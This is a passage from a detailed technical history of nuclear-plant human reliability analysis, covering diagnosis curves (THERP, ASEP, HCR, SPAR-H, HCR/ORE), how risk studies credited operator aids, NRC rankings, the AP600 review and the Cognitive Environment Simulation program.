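The NRC's draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) came out eighteen months after Three Mile Island. Its method is called THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The contents list has chapters on alarms, displays, valves, written procedures and stress, but none on diagnosis. The closest entries are a comment on errors of judgment and a case study of two status lamps at Three Mile Island. The draft does have a table of the error reductions to expect from good ergonomics, but its tasks are mostly ones like reading a gauge or turning a valve.

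The final edition of the *Handbook*, published in 1983, added two diagnosis curves, a screening curve and a nominal curve. Analysts use the screening curve first because it is deliberately pessimistic. If an accident sequence contributes little to the total risk even with the screening value, they keep that value. For the other sequences, they use the nominal curve.

| Minutes since the first clear signal | Screening probability of no correct diagnosis | Nominal probability |
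|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

The nominal values have uncertainty bounds of a factor of ten either way up to 30 minutes, and a factor of 30 after that. They apply to a single abnormal event. If a second event follows closely, the crew is credited with ten minutes less to diagnose it, so the nominal value at 30 minutes is 0.01 instead of 0.001. This would apply to a case like the stuck relief valve at Davis-Besse.

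The nominal curve is so steep between 10 and 30 minutes that a few extra minutes greatly reduce the probability of failed diagnosis. If a crew has 20 minutes and an aid warns it 5 minutes before the first alarm would have, the probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.003. EPRI's first disturbance analysis system gave operators minutes of extra warning in its slower transients, so in principle it could have received credit of that size.

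The curve rests on little evidence. The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices*, a 2006 review of the methods in common use, says that most of THERP's sparse data date from the 1960s and that a single generic curve oversimplifies why crews misdiagnose.

### A shorter procedure and its rules

A full THERP analysis takes much specialist work, so Swain (1987), in *Accident Sequence Evaluation Program*, shortened it for engineers who were not specialists in human error. The resulting procedure, ASEP, adds the probability of a failed diagnosis to the probability of a failed action. It keeps the nominal curve but gives rules for when to move to the edge of the uncertainty band.

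| Curve | When to use it | Value at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | The event is a well-known classic, operators have practised it in simulator refresher training, and interviews show that they all recognise its pattern and know what to do | 0.0001 |
| Nominal | Operators have all practised the event in refresher training, or neither of the other rules applies | 0.001 |
| Upper bound | Training omits the event or covers it only before operators get their licences, or interviews show that some operators do not know its pattern | 0.01 |

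These rules concern what the operators know and have practised, not the displays. A plant that installed an expert system and changed nothing else would therefore stay on the same curve. The interviews test whether operators recognise the pattern themselves, although an analyst might argue that the aid shows it to them.

An aid could even raise the estimated probability of a failed diagnosis. If a utility cut back practice in diagnosis because the computer now did the diagnosing, its crews might move from the lower-bound curve to the upper one, a hundredfold increase. Bainbridge had much the same worry about operators who seldom practise.

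### The Human Cognitive Reliability model

The Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model, which Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic wrote for EPRI in 1984, came closest to providing a place for the aids because it has a factor for the quality of the control room interface. The factor's best grade is for a room with advanced operator aids.

The model divides the time available, *t*, by the median time that crews need, *T*. The probability that a crew has not responded by time *t* is

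*P*(*t*) = exp{ −[ (*t*/*T* − *C*) / *A* ]^*B* }.

The constants *A*, *B* and *C* depend on the kind of thinking the task needs. The three kinds come from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen.

| Type of behaviour | Example | *A* | *B* | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | A practised response to a familiar alarm | 0.407 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Rule-based | Following a known procedure for a recognised situation | 0.601 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
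| Knowledge-based | Reasoning from first principles in an unfamiliar situation | 0.791 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

*C* sets a minimum response time, which for rule-based behaviour is 0.6 of the median time. The formula applies only after that.

The analyst starts from a median time for an average crew under normal conditions and adjusts it with three factors, for experience, stress and interface:

*T* = *T*(nominal) × (1 + *K*₁)(1 + *K*₂)(1 + *K*₃).

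The interface factor *K*₃ ranges from −0.22, the credit for an advanced aid, to +0.92. An expert crew gets the same credit relative to an average one.

Suppose that a rule-based task has a median response time of 10 minutes, that the crew has 30 minutes, and that the other two factors are zero. Without an aid, *t*/*T* is 3, so

*P* = exp{ −[ (3 − 0.6)/0.601 ]^0.9 } = exp(−3.48) ≈ 0.031.

With an advanced aid the median falls to 7.8 minutes and *t*/*T* rises to 3.85, so

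*P* = exp{ −[ (3.85 − 0.6)/0.601 ]^0.9 } = exp(−4.56) ≈ 0.010.

A 22 percent cut in response time has cut the failure probability by two thirds. The table repeats the calculation for the other grades.

| Interface | *K*₃ | Median time | Failure probability at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced operator aids | −0.22 | 7.8 minutes | 0.010 |
| Good displays that combine information for the operator | 0 | 10 minutes | 0.031 |
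| Well-designed displays, but the operator must combine the information | 0.44 | 14.4 minutes | 0.10 |
| Displays without human factors design | 0.78 | 17.8 minutes | 0.18 |
| Needed displays not directly visible | 0.92 | 19.2 minutes | 0.22 |

A plant with poorly designed panels would gain more from fixing them than a plant with good panels would gain from adding an aid. A safety parameter display would probably move a plant from the third row to the second, since it is meant to gather scattered readings. The credit for an expert system would be added to that gain.

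The factor assumes that the aid works and gives correct advice. If the aid is out of service a tenth of the time, and the crew then does as well as a crew that never had one, the average failure probability rises from 0.010 to 0.0125. Wrong advice has a much larger effect, and the HCR model has no term for it. If the aid misleads the crew into failure on 2 percent of occasions, the probability rises to about 0.030, and most of the credit for the aid is lost.

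### The interface multiplier in SPAR-H

SPAR-H, a method that Idaho National Laboratory developed for the NRC's own plant risk models, was published in final form in 2005. It gives every diagnosis a nominal failure probability of 0.01 and every action 0.001, and multiplies these by eight performance shaping factors. Time is one of these factors, so SPAR-H has no continuous curve.

For diagnosis, SPAR-H's interface multiplier is 0.5 for a good interface, 1 for an ordinary one, 10 for a poor one and 50 for one that is missing or misleading. An aid can therefore at best halve the estimate, from 0.01 to 0.005, whereas the HCR model would allow a cut of two thirds. SPAR-H gives symptom-based procedures the same 0.5 multiplier as a good interface.

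The gap between the multipliers of 0.5 and 50 matters for an aid that is sometimes wrong. Suppose the interface counts as good when the aid's advice is right and as misleading when it is wrong. The average failure probability is then 0.005(1 − *w*) + 0.5*w*, where *w* is the share of wrong advice. It exceeds the original 0.01 once *w* is above about 1 percent. SPAR-H does not ask the analyst to average the grades in this way, and an analyst who simply rates the interface as good leaves out the effect of the wrong advice.

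### Where an aid could enter

Taken together, the methods offer several routes.

| Route | Method and assumption | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | HCR; the aid starts the clock 5 minutes sooner | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| Shorter median time | HCR; interface factor of −0.22 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| Another curve | HCR; the aid turns a knowledge-based task into a rule-based one | 0.081 | 0.031 |
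| Another curve | ASEP; lower bound instead of nominal | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Multiplier | SPAR-H; good interface instead of ordinary | 0.01 | 0.005 |

All the rows assume a crew with 30 minutes for a diagnosis, and the HCR rows also assume a median of 10 minutes. The estimates without an aid run from 0.001 to 0.081, a larger difference than any aid in the table makes. An analyst's choice of method could therefore affect the estimate more than whether the plant had an aid.

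The third row probably fits an expert system best in principle. An unfamiliar disturbance forces the crew to reason from first principles, and a correct diagnosis on the screen would let the crew follow a procedure instead. This argument fails for disturbances that the aid's rules do not cover.

An aid could also lower the floor, which is the failure probability that remains however long the crew has. The HCR curve has no floor. With two hours available and a median response time of 10 minutes, it gives a failure probability of about 0.0000007, which an advanced aid would cut to about 0.00000002. Neither figure is believable, so analysts often set a minimum. A minimum such as the 0.00001 used in SPAR-H removes the aid's forty-fold improvement, because both cases are assigned the same value.

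A floor has a real meaning, however, because some crews settle on a wrong explanation and keep it no matter how much time they have. If one crew in a thousand does this, the failure probability at two hours is 0.001 whatever the median response time. An aid that makes crews 22 percent faster barely changes that probability, but one that corrects half of the mistaken crews halves it. The crew at Three Mile Island needed help correcting a wrong explanation, but the HCR interface factor accounts only for faster response.

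An analyst should not simply multiply the crew's failure probability by the aid's, because that would treat the two as independent. Whitehead (1987), in *Recovery Actions in PRA for the Risk Methods Integration and Evaluation Program*, discusses a similar question about recovery actions, the steps a crew can take to undo a failure, and suggests considering credit for two of them in the same accident if completely separate groups carry them out or if they are an hour or two apart. An aid meets neither condition because it advises the same crew at the same moment, often using the same sensors.

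### What simulator data showed

EPRI ran its Operator Reliability Experiments, which timed crews on training simulators, to check the HCR model's hypothesized constants. Moieni, Spurgin and Singh (1994), in *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology*, explain how such data become a curve. The analyst orders all the crews' response times and plots the share of crews that has not yet responded against time. Five crews that respond after 6, 8, 10, 13 and 17 minutes give five points on the curve, with the median at 10 minutes.

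The method that came out of the experiments, called HCR/ORE, is quite different from the 1984 model. It fits a lognormal distribution, a bell curve in the logarithm of time, with the median *T* and a spread *σ*. The probability of no response by time *t* is

*P*(*t*) = 1 − Φ( ln(*t*/*T*) / *σ* ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three types of behaviour have gone. So have the multipliers for experience, stress and interface. According to the NRC review, the method assumes that most influences are already present in the simulator times of the plant's own crews. An aid would earn credit only if crews used it on the simulator and their times improved, which is a much better basis than a factor chosen from a list.

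In the earlier case, with a median of 10 minutes and 30 minutes available, an assumed spread of 0.6 gives a failure probability of 0.034, close to the HCR result. Cutting the median to 7.8 minutes lowers the probability to 0.012. Keeping the median at 10 minutes and narrowing the spread to 0.5 lowers it to 0.014. An aid that helped only the slowest crews could therefore reduce the failure probability about as much as one that helped every crew a little, but a trial that compared average response times would largely miss this benefit.

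The failures that matter in a PRA are rare. If 3 percent of crews would fail, the chance that a sample of 15 crews includes no failure is about 63 percent. The analyst then has to estimate the 3 percent by extending a curve of assumed shape well beyond the slowest crew in the sample. Confirming directly that an aid cuts failures from 3.1 to 1.0 percent would take about 700 simulator runs with the aid and 700 without, for the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Confirming the shorter median diagnosis time would take about 90 runs of each kind, which is still a large trial for a single accident scenario.

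EPRI's team thought that collecting data by the original method took too much labour. Moieni and colleagues describe the software built in response, OPERAS, which recorded alarms, plant variables and operator actions directly from the simulator. They list evaluating operator aids, such as computerized emergency procedures, among its uses. The utilities with the first installations, at Diablo Canyon in California and Millstone 1 in Connecticut, used it or planned to use it mostly to give feedback in training and to check procedures and simulator accuracy.

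The experiments' data are hard for outsiders to judge because, according to the NRC review, the simulator results behind the lognormal assumption are not public. The review counts the use of real measurements as a strength but questions whether the method can consistently rank human errors correctly without help from other methods.

Whitehead used times from a separate set of simulator drills, based on accident scenarios from the PRA of the LaSalle 2 plant in Illinois. The analysts sorted the crews' actions into ten groups by operational similarity and statistical tests, and each group has its own lognormal curve. The time for diagnosis is the total time minus the time for the physical action. In his example, a valve fails to open automatically, and somebody has 80 minutes to diagnose the failure, walk to the valve and open it with a hand crank. If the walk and the cranking take 25 minutes,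 55 remain for diagnosis.

Because of that subtraction, an aid that speeds diagnosis helps little when most of the 80 minutes are spare, but a great deal when the walk takes 70 of them. Whitehead told analysts to find another model or run their own drills for any action that did not fit one of his groups. The same caution seems right for a control room with a new aid, because the times came from crews without it.

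The NRC also checked ASEP against examination results. *A Limited Assessment of the ASEP Human Reliability Analysis Procedure* (Gore, Dukelow and colleagues, 1995) covers 4,071 critical tasks that individual operators performed in simulator examinations to keep their licences. The operators failed 45 of them, or 1.1 percent. Licensing examiners from the Pacific Northwest Laboratory applied ASEP to a random sample of 162 tasks and to all 45 failures. On average, the estimates were about twice the observed failure rate. Small estimates were close to the observed rates, but large ones were considerably too high.

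This result is fairly favorable to ASEP, since Swain intended it to err on the pessimistic side. The estimates also did better than chance at separating hard tasks from easy ones. But the test covered only actions that followed a diagnosis, so it did not measure the accuracy of the diagnosis curve. It also covered individuals taking examinations rather than crews responding to accidents. Gore and colleagues had almost no information about each plant's instruments or their layout, so they could not have tested a correction for better displays.

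### Time as a stand-in for understanding

All these curves use time as a proxy for whether the crew understands the plant. This is reasonable for a crew that is undecided and still gathering evidence, because each minute brings more readings and another chance for somebody to notice the answer. It is a poor proxy when the crew is already sure of a wrong answer.

The crew at Three Mile Island took 138 minutes to suspect the relief valve. The nominal THERP curve gives a probability of about one in 18,000 that a crew still lacks a correct diagnosis at that point. The upper bound, which suits a crew that had not trained for the event, gives about one in 600. A single accident cannot refute either figure, and the curve was produced after the training reforms that followed the accident. But the failure had little to do with the time available. The operators trusted the high pressurizer level and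 blamed the hot discharge pipe on a valve they already knew leaked.

Crews can also fail because they share a mistake. Moieni and colleagues report that an error in a procedure for restoring main feedwater kept 14 or 15 crews at one plant from recovering it on the simulator. More time would not have helped, since the crews were following the procedure. The utility found the error by watching the crews and corrected it. A computerized procedure that copied the original text would have contained the same error.

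Operators can also delay for reasons other than confusion. At Davis-Besse, for example, the shift supervisor was reluctant to start feed and bleed. In a curve fitted to action times, his hesitation would appear as slow diagnosis, and an analyst might then give a diagnostic aid credit for shortening it.

The NRC review concludes that a method in which time alone stands for all the causes of human failure is not appropriate by itself when the question is what causes those failures. The question about operator aids is largely of this kind, because a utility choosing between an alarm filter and an expert system needs to know which cause of failure each one removes.

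EPRI developed an alternative, the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, partly from the errors that crews made in the Operator Reliability Experiments. The analyst answers questions along eight decision trees, each for a different way the crew could go wrong. One tree covers information that is unavailable in the control room, another covers misleading indications, and another covers procedure steps that the operators could misunderstand. The analyst adds up the probabilities from the trees, with credit for errors that the crew itself would catch.

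An aid fits this scheme more naturally than it fits a curve. Signal validation could change the answer to the question about misleading indications, and a procedure tracker could reduce skipped steps. The analyst would have to state which error the aid prevents, and a reviewer could then challenge that specific claim. The method is limited because its probabilities come from THERP by way of expert judgment, it treats the eight causes as independent, and it was not designed for situations where time is short. Analysts can add their own trees, for instance for a crew that follows wrong advice from a computer, but the method gives no guidance on how to draw them.

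## Whether risk studies gave operator aids credit

Analysts could account for an operator aid through the diagnosis curves and multipliers, but they didn't have to. When someone claims that a 1980s aid got risk credit, the reduction in estimated risk could be in any of three places.

| Kind of credit | Where it appears | Example for a diagnostic aid |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed by a method | A handbook or model for human reliability analysis | A factor that shortens the crew's median response time by 22 percent |
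| Taken in a plant's PRA | The human error probabilities for one plant | A lower chance that this plant's crew misdiagnoses a tube rupture |
| Assumed in a ranking | A regulator's comparison of possible safety improvements | 2 percent fewer operator errors at an average plant |

A method can allow credit for an operator aid even if no plant ever takes that credit. Credit in a ranking is usually for an aid that most plants have not installed, and it helps decide whether the aid is worth pursuing. Only credit taken in a plant's PRA lowers that plant's estimated accident frequency.

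### The case for credit

An analyst who wants to give an aid credit in a plant's PRA needs four premises:

1. Errors of diagnosis make up a noticeable part of the plant's risk.
2. Crews diagnose more reliably with the aid than without it.
3. The aid works during the accidents in question.
4. The aid's errors are independent of the crew's.

If all four hold, the PRA should use a lower human error probability for a plant with the aid than for the same plant without it.

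The evidence for the first premise is good but indirect. Moieni, Spurgin and Singh write in *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology part II* that generic and plant-specific PRAs corroborate the importance of human interactions. But they use that term for maintenance, calibration and work on local equipment as well as control-room actions, so human interactions could contribute much of the risk even if diagnosis contributes little. Symptom-based procedures reduce the contribution from diagnosis further if crews really can follow them without identifying the event.

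Whether the second premise holds depends on the aid. Operators diagnosed better with DISKET at Halden, but operators in Idaho did no better with the response tree. A PRA also requires an estimate of how much the aid changes the probability of failure, and most trials instead measured speed or accuracy on faults that the designers had already modelled.

The NRC's reviews of safety parameter displays are strong evidence against the third premise. Many of the displays locked up just after a reactor shutdown, when everyone used them at once, so an aid's average availability over the year can overstate its availability in an accident. Better computers have not eliminated the problem. O'Hara, Gunther and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions*, developed guidance for NRC reviewers on how such conditions affect operators.

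The fourth premise is independence, meaning that a wrong diagnosis by the aid does not make a wrong diagnosis by the crew more likely. This premise fails if both rely on the same faulty sensor, if the aid's rules come from a mistaken procedure that the crew also follows, or if the crew simply believes the aid.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much the last two premises matter. Suppose a crew fails with a probability of 0.01 without the aid and 0.002 with correct advice. The aid is out of service 5 percent of the time. When it gives wrong advice, which happens 2 percent of the time, the crew's failure probability rises to 0.2.

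| State of the aid | Share of the time | Crew's failure probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working and right | 0.93 | 0.002 | 0.0019 |
| Out of service | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Working and wrong | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.0040 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.0064 |

The failure probability is about 0.006, so the aid improves the crew's reliability by a factor of about 1.6. An analyst who assumed the aid always worked and was always right would have claimed a factor of five.

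Outages add little to the total here, which would be 0.0024 if the aid never gave wrong advice. The total would be 0.0026 if crews could disregard wrong advice and do as well as crews without an aid. Nearly all the lost benefit therefore comes from crews following wrong advice. With these figures, an aid that was wrong just under 4 percent of the time would be no better than having none.

Maintenance records could have provided the outage figure. The other inputs were much harder to get, because scenario tests did not give a rate of wrong advice and trials had seldom measured how crews responded to such advice.

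### How the NRC ranked control room improvements

The NRC needed some estimate anyway, because it had to decide which of the many possible improvements in its action plan after Three Mile Island to pursue. For each control room item, the Pacific Northwest Laboratory estimated the percentage by which the improvement would reduce operator errors. It then lowered the operator-error terms by that percentage in an existing risk study of Oconee-3, a pressurized water reactor in South Carolina, and recalculated the frequency of core melt. Grand Gulf-1 in Mississippi represented the boiling water reactors.

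The next step was to convert the change into radiation dose to the public, measured in man-rem (one rem to each of 100 people is 100 man-rem). The NRC multiplied the dose avoided by the number of affected plants and their remaining years, and compared the result with the cost.

| Item | Assumed effect | Core melts avoided per million reactor-years (pressurized water reactors) | Total dose avoided | Total cost | Man-rem avoided per million dollars |
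|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety system status monitoring | 2 percent fewer operator errors | 0.87 | 12,000 man-rem | $48.6 million | About 250 |
| Control room design standard | 3 percent fewer operator errors | 0.9 | 840 man-rem | $1.39 million | 600 |
| Disturbance analysis systems | 2 percent fewer operator errors and about 10 percent fewer transients | 4.4 | 53,000 man-rem | $363 million | About 150 |

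The figure of 600 comes from the NRC's *Task I.D*, and the other two figures in that column follow from the doses and costs. The design standard avoids only a small total dose because the NRC assumed that it would affect only 15 future plants, compared with 71 plants for status monitoring and 134 for disturbance analysis.

Status monitoring uses a panel to show when a safety system is bypassed or out of service, for example because somebody left a valve in the wrong position after maintenance. The 2 percent estimate was an average, since the NRC expected a modest but significant reduction in errors at some plants and no discernible effect at others. It warned that the benefit could vary widely because the score relied so heavily on this estimate. The NRC gave the item medium priority and closed it in 1993 without new requirements.

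The ranking has no risk figure for the safety parameter display system because the NRC had already made the system a requirement. The laboratory's own account, *Guidelines for Nuclear Power Plant Safety Issue Prioritization Information Development* (Andrews, Bickford and colleagues, 1985), does give a figure for this kind of aid. It describes the research item that included disturbance analysis as partly a matter of adding "an advanced diagnostic system such as the Safety Parameter Display System", and gives that item the same 2 percent.

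### Disturbance analysis in the ranking

For disturbance analysis, the NRC also assumed that operators with early warning could stop some transients before the reactor had to shut down. It counted only slow transients, which took more than 30 minutes to develop or to force a shutdown. It assumed that operators could act on 80 percent of these and that a quarter of their actions would succeed, so the aid would stop one slow transient in five.

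A pressurized water reactor had 4.63 slow transients a year by this count, so the aid would prevent 0.93 of them, or about 9 percent of the 9.8 transients of all kinds. For boiling water reactors the reduction is about 12 percent. But in its conclusion on the item, the NRC referred to cutting transients "by a factor of 2", which its own calculation does not support.

Most of the estimated safety benefit came from these avoided transients. In the ranking of the design standard, a 3 percent reduction in operator errors at Oconee-3 avoided 0.9 core melts per million reactor-years, so a 2 percent reduction should avoid about 0.6, leaving about 3.8 of the 4.4 for the transients. The NRC credited the aid mainly with preventing transients, the original purpose of EPRI's first system, and only slightly with helping crews diagnose an accident once it had begun.

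The avoided shutdowns would also have saved money. Each would have lasted three quarters of a day on average, and the NRC put replacement power at $300,000 a day. Over 30 years and 134 plants, the savings came to $870 million, while installing and running the systems would have cost the industry about $360 million. If the assumptions held, utilities would have had a net gain of about $500 million.

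The item received medium priority, but a more detailed staff review did not accept the safety estimate. The staff concluded that the economic benefit did not justify requiring the systems, because "the assumed safety benefit was too uncertain", and that more research was needed on how the systems affected operators. In 1988 the NRC reclassified the item and moved it into its research on advanced controls. It closed the item in 1995, after its joint project with EPRI had produced the guidelines on verifying and validating expert systems. Those guidelines do not include an estimate of how much an aid reduces operator error, which the staff had wanted researched.

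### Where the 2 percent came from

Andrews and colleagues explain that a panel of four staff members estimated the percentages using an informal version of the Delphi technique, in which experts compare and revise their estimates until they roughly agree. The panel thought that all possible improvements together could at most halve operator errors, so two percent is one twenty-fifth of the reduction it considered attainable.

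The panel chose such a small number because it assumed that new equipment would have limited value in an already complicated control room unless the utility also redesigned the room. Otherwise, the added complexity would tend to cancel the benefit. Its 2 percent estimate for status monitoring depended on a redesign at the same time. The panel expected diagnostic equipment to become a main source of information for the operators and to help even without a redesign, but its estimate for that equipment was also 2 percent.

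Andrews and colleagues acknowledged that a different panel might have given substantially different numbers. They looked for better data, but the only readily available source they found was the NRC's *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*, which they thought too detailed for the purpose. They wrote that this level of analysis might not be adequate for regulatory action on a specific issue. The staff's later doubts about disturbance analysis are consistent with that warning.

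The panel's estimates also overlapped, because it judged most improvements as if each were the only one, although a better display and better training may prevent the same error. Andrews and colleagues suggested subtracting the overlap. In their example, one improvement achieves 20 percent of the attainable maximum and another achieves 30 percent. The overlap is 20 percent of 30 percent, or 6 percent, so together they achieve 44 percent of the maximum instead of 50. Since the maximum is a halving of errors, the two reduce errors by 22 percent instead of 25. For two improvements that each reduce errors by 2 percent, the correction lowers the total only from 4 to about 3.9 percent, so double counting matters less here than the weakness of the 2 percent estimate itself.

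The 2 percent credit is compatible with the much larger credit that the methods allowed. The HCR model's factor for an advanced aid could cut the probability of a late diagnosis by two thirds, and SPAR-H later allowed a cut of half. Those credits apply to one diagnosis in one accident, while the ranking spread its credit over all the operator errors in the main accident sequences. An aid that halved 4 percent of those errors and didn't affect the rest would yield a credit of exactly 2 percent, though nobody had measured whether 4 percent was the right share.

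The laboratory separately used a staff questionnaire to rank six elements of the NRC's human factors programme. Management and training ranked highest, each estimated to avoid more than 50,000 man-rem. Procedures and the interface between operators and machines ranked about equally in the middle. These were also judgments, but they suggest that the people advising the NRC expected less from new screens than from good management and training.

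### Plant PRAs and the individual plant examinations

Around 1990, every American plant had to produce its own risk study under the individual plant examinations programme. Julius, Moieni and colleagues (2014) recall in *Next Generation Human Reliability Analysis* that between 1984 and 1992 EPRI developed its methods for estimating diagnosis errors to complement the NRC's, and that the methods and data predate digital control systems. An analyst on an examination could in principle have used the HCR model's interface factor.

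That option did not last. Simulator experiments failed to support the model's three types of behaviour, and EPRI's standard software for human reliability analysis, developed after 2000 by a users' group that grew to represent all American nuclear plants, left the HCR model out. The changes that the group did make show what kinds of help earned credit in practice:

- It divided THERP's probabilities of skipping a procedure step by three, to allow for procedures that set out the expected response and the alternative in a fixed format.
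- It rated the chance of choosing the wrong switch as negligible if the switch is unlike all the others, for instance because it has a cover and a different colour.
- It allowed credit for catching a diagnosis error through five kinds of check: by the operator, by extra crew, by the shift technical advisor (an engineer who assists the crew), by the next shift and by the plant's emergency support centre.

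A page layout and a painted switch could therefore lower an error probability by a stated amount. People do all five checks. The software's default method for diagnosis, the Cause-Based Decision Tree method, can still credit an aid indirectly. The software later added SPAR-H, which has a multiplier for a good interface, but there was no longer a grade specifically for advanced operator aids.

Other settings limit the benefit of any aid. The software suggests crediting only one check per type of failure, though the user can override this when there is plenty of time. For HCR/ORE, it also applies a lower bound to the estimate, typically 0.0001.

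An aid may also have received implicit credit. If a plant's crews used a safety parameter display on the simulator, the response times that went into HCR/ORE already included its effect, good or bad. The resulting PRA would show only a median and a spread, so a reader could not separate the display's effect from those of training and procedures.

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Critical Operator Actions* (1998) surveys human reliability analysis in the risk studies of its member countries. It has sections on wrong actions, dependence between errors, recovery and the design changes that such analyses prompted, but none on operator aids. Risk studies evidently influenced control rooms by showing which actions needed support, even where they did not later quantify its effect.

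This evidence covers the methods and a survey of their use, but not the individual plant examinations, each of which has its own list of operator actions. One of those examinations may well explicitly credit a safety parameter display or an alarm system. The methods are still in use. Kancev and Hausherr (2025) compare THERP with HCR/ORE for the diagnosis part of operator actions in a new risk study of the Gösgen plant in Switzerland.

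### The AP600 and other new designs

Designers were most likely to claim credit for operator aids in a new reactor with a computerized control room. Westinghouse's AP600, which the NRC reviewed in the 1990s, had a digital interface that was meant to help operators make decisions. In *Comments on the AP600 Draft Implementation Plan for Integrating Human Reliability Analysis*, Huffman (1995) sent Westinghouse the NRC staff's view of how the risk study had treated the interface.

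The staff found that the human reliability analysis did not account for the new interface because Westinghouse had finished the analysis before it designed the interface. Westinghouse confirmed that it had not adjusted the error probabilities for "the use of advanced digital technology" or for the operator's new role as a monitor and decision maker. The risk study therefore took no explicit credit for the aids and made no allowance for errors they might cause.

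The staff did not assume that an adjustment would lower the probabilities, because operators trained to question their procedures might spend extra time checking information, and many important actions had to be taken quickly. The staff also called the existing figures very optimistic for a plant that had no emergency procedures and no settled control room layout. Westinghouse agreed to test its assumptions about operators in the finished control room and to revise the analysis if necessary, but did not agree to validate the probabilities.

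The low figures came from credit for procedures and people. *Transmittal of Information Discussing AP600 Level 2 Human Actions* (Rempe 1995) forwarded a review by Harold Blackman of the Idaho national laboratory, which covered human actions in the part of the PRA that deals with releases from the containment. Westinghouse had assumed that its symptom-based procedures removed the need for diagnosis, so it included no diagnosis errors. It had also credited up to three chances to catch each mistake, through the shift technical advisor, the senior operator and having more than an hour to spare. This was more than Blackman had ever seen in a PRA. He objected that operators still diagnose, and sometimes skip ahead in a procedure when they think they know what the event is.

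If a PRA sets the probability of a wrong diagnosis to zero, no diagnostic aid can lower it. Blackman's recalculation of one action suggests that an aid would have lost little credit this way in that case. Westinghouse had estimated the probability of failure at about 0.0025. Blackman got 0.0083 by assuming fewer checks and closer dependence between them, and 0.027 by including a diagnosis task and assuming fewer checks. But failure to diagnose accounted for only 0.0005 of the 0.027. Almost all the rest came from choosing the wrong control or skipping a step. Blackman did not run his figures through the whole PRA, so he could not say whether they changed the plant's risk.

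Westinghouse's position does not show how other designers of the time handled the question. Combustion Engineering's System 80+, another advanced design with a computerized control room, had its own PRA, which the AP600 documents do not cover.

Two decades later, human reliability methods still had no agreed way to treat digital interfaces. Boring (2014), in *Human Reliability Analysis for Digital Human-Machine Interfaces*, reports that none of the methods in common American use had been designed for them. For example, one of THERP's tables for reading displays has a single entry for digital indicators and seven for analogue meters. Boring expected computerized procedures to make skipped steps less likely, but pointed out that, unlike paper procedures, they can fail because of software faults. Boring and Gertman (2012), in *Current Human Reliability Analysis Methods Applied to Computerized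 Procedures*, had tried the existing methods on computerized procedures before any American plant used such procedures in its main control room.

Boring learned from informal discussions with one designer of small reactors that all the human failures it had found significant for risk involved the digital interface. The designer lacked a suitable method for analyzing these failures, so it gave them conservative screening values. The analysis would therefore have given no credit to an interface that made them less likely.

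## Computer simulations of operator reasoning in human reliability analysis

The methods used in plant risk studies estimate how likely a crew is to misjudge an accident, but they hardly explain how the misjudgment would happen. In the late 1980s the NRC funded a different approach, in which an artificial intelligence program simulated the operator's reasoning. Unlike an operator aid, which should help correct a crew's mistakes, this program had to make the same mistakes a crew would, so that analysts could find dangerous situations in advance.

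The Cognitive Environment Simulation (CES) was a program by D. D. Woods and E. M. Roth of Westinghouse and H. E. Pople of the University of Pittsburgh. Pople had built CADUCEUS, a diagnostic program for internal medicine, and CES ran on software derived from it. *Cognitive Environment Simulation* (1987) covers only "intention formation", its term for deciding what to do, because analysts already had methods for errors in carrying out a decision. Woods, Roth and Pople also point out that a wrong intention can defeat several safety systems at once. A second injection pump protects against the failure of the first, but an operator who is wrongly convinced that the reactor has too much water will turn off both.

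### A program in the operator's place

Woods and colleagues compared CES to the computer codes that calculate how reactor coolant behaves in accidents nobody can stage. It worked in a cycle:

1. A plant simulator supplied readings, which in the later tests were 188 values every ten seconds. They formed a "virtual display board" that held only what a crew could see in the control room.
2. The program worked out how the readings should behave under the influences it had already identified. If the pumps were adding slightly less water than was draining off, for instance, the pressurizer level should fall slowly.
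3. When a reading departed from that expectation, the program searched for a cause. Its knowledge consisted of links between causes and effects that worked in both directions, each with a strength from 1 to 5. A broken steam generator tube always tends to lower the pressurizer level, but a falling level only hints at a broken tube.
4. It kept competing explanations open and revised them as new readings arrived.
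5. It chose an action from a list of options with fixed values. To cool the reactor, sending steam to the condenser was worth 10, and feed and bleed was worth −5. A person carried out the choice on the simulator, which changed the next readings.

CES logged its reasoning throughout, so an analyst could compare its assessment of the plant with the true state. The analyst could make the incident harder, for example by failing a sensor, or weaken the program. Removing a piece of knowledge represented a gap in training, and other settings narrowed the program's attention or made it prone to fixation, which means keeping an explanation despite contrary evidence.

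Woods and colleagues assumed that an operator with the same knowledge and limits as the program would look at the same data and form the same intentions, but they did not claim that the program worked like a brain in detail. Only a comparison with real crews could test their assumption.

### A tube rupture with a missing alarm

In July 1987 five specialists in artificial intelligence, human performance and risk analysis reviewed the Cognitive Environment Simulation (CES). They agreed that it advanced the field but called it "green" and untested, and recommended running it on incidents that real crews had already handled. *The Cognitive Environment Simulation as a Tool for Modeling Human Performance* (Woods, Pople and Roth, 1990) reports the results for three versions of a steam generator tube rupture.

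In the textbook version, the broken tube was the only fault. Ten seconds after the break, CES detected that the pressurizer level was falling faster than the known flows could explain, and inferred a possible leak. Within two minutes, radiation in the steam system indicated a broken tube. The program took almost nine minutes to identify the affected steam generator, because it needed evidence of a level that kept rising after the feedwater had stopped.

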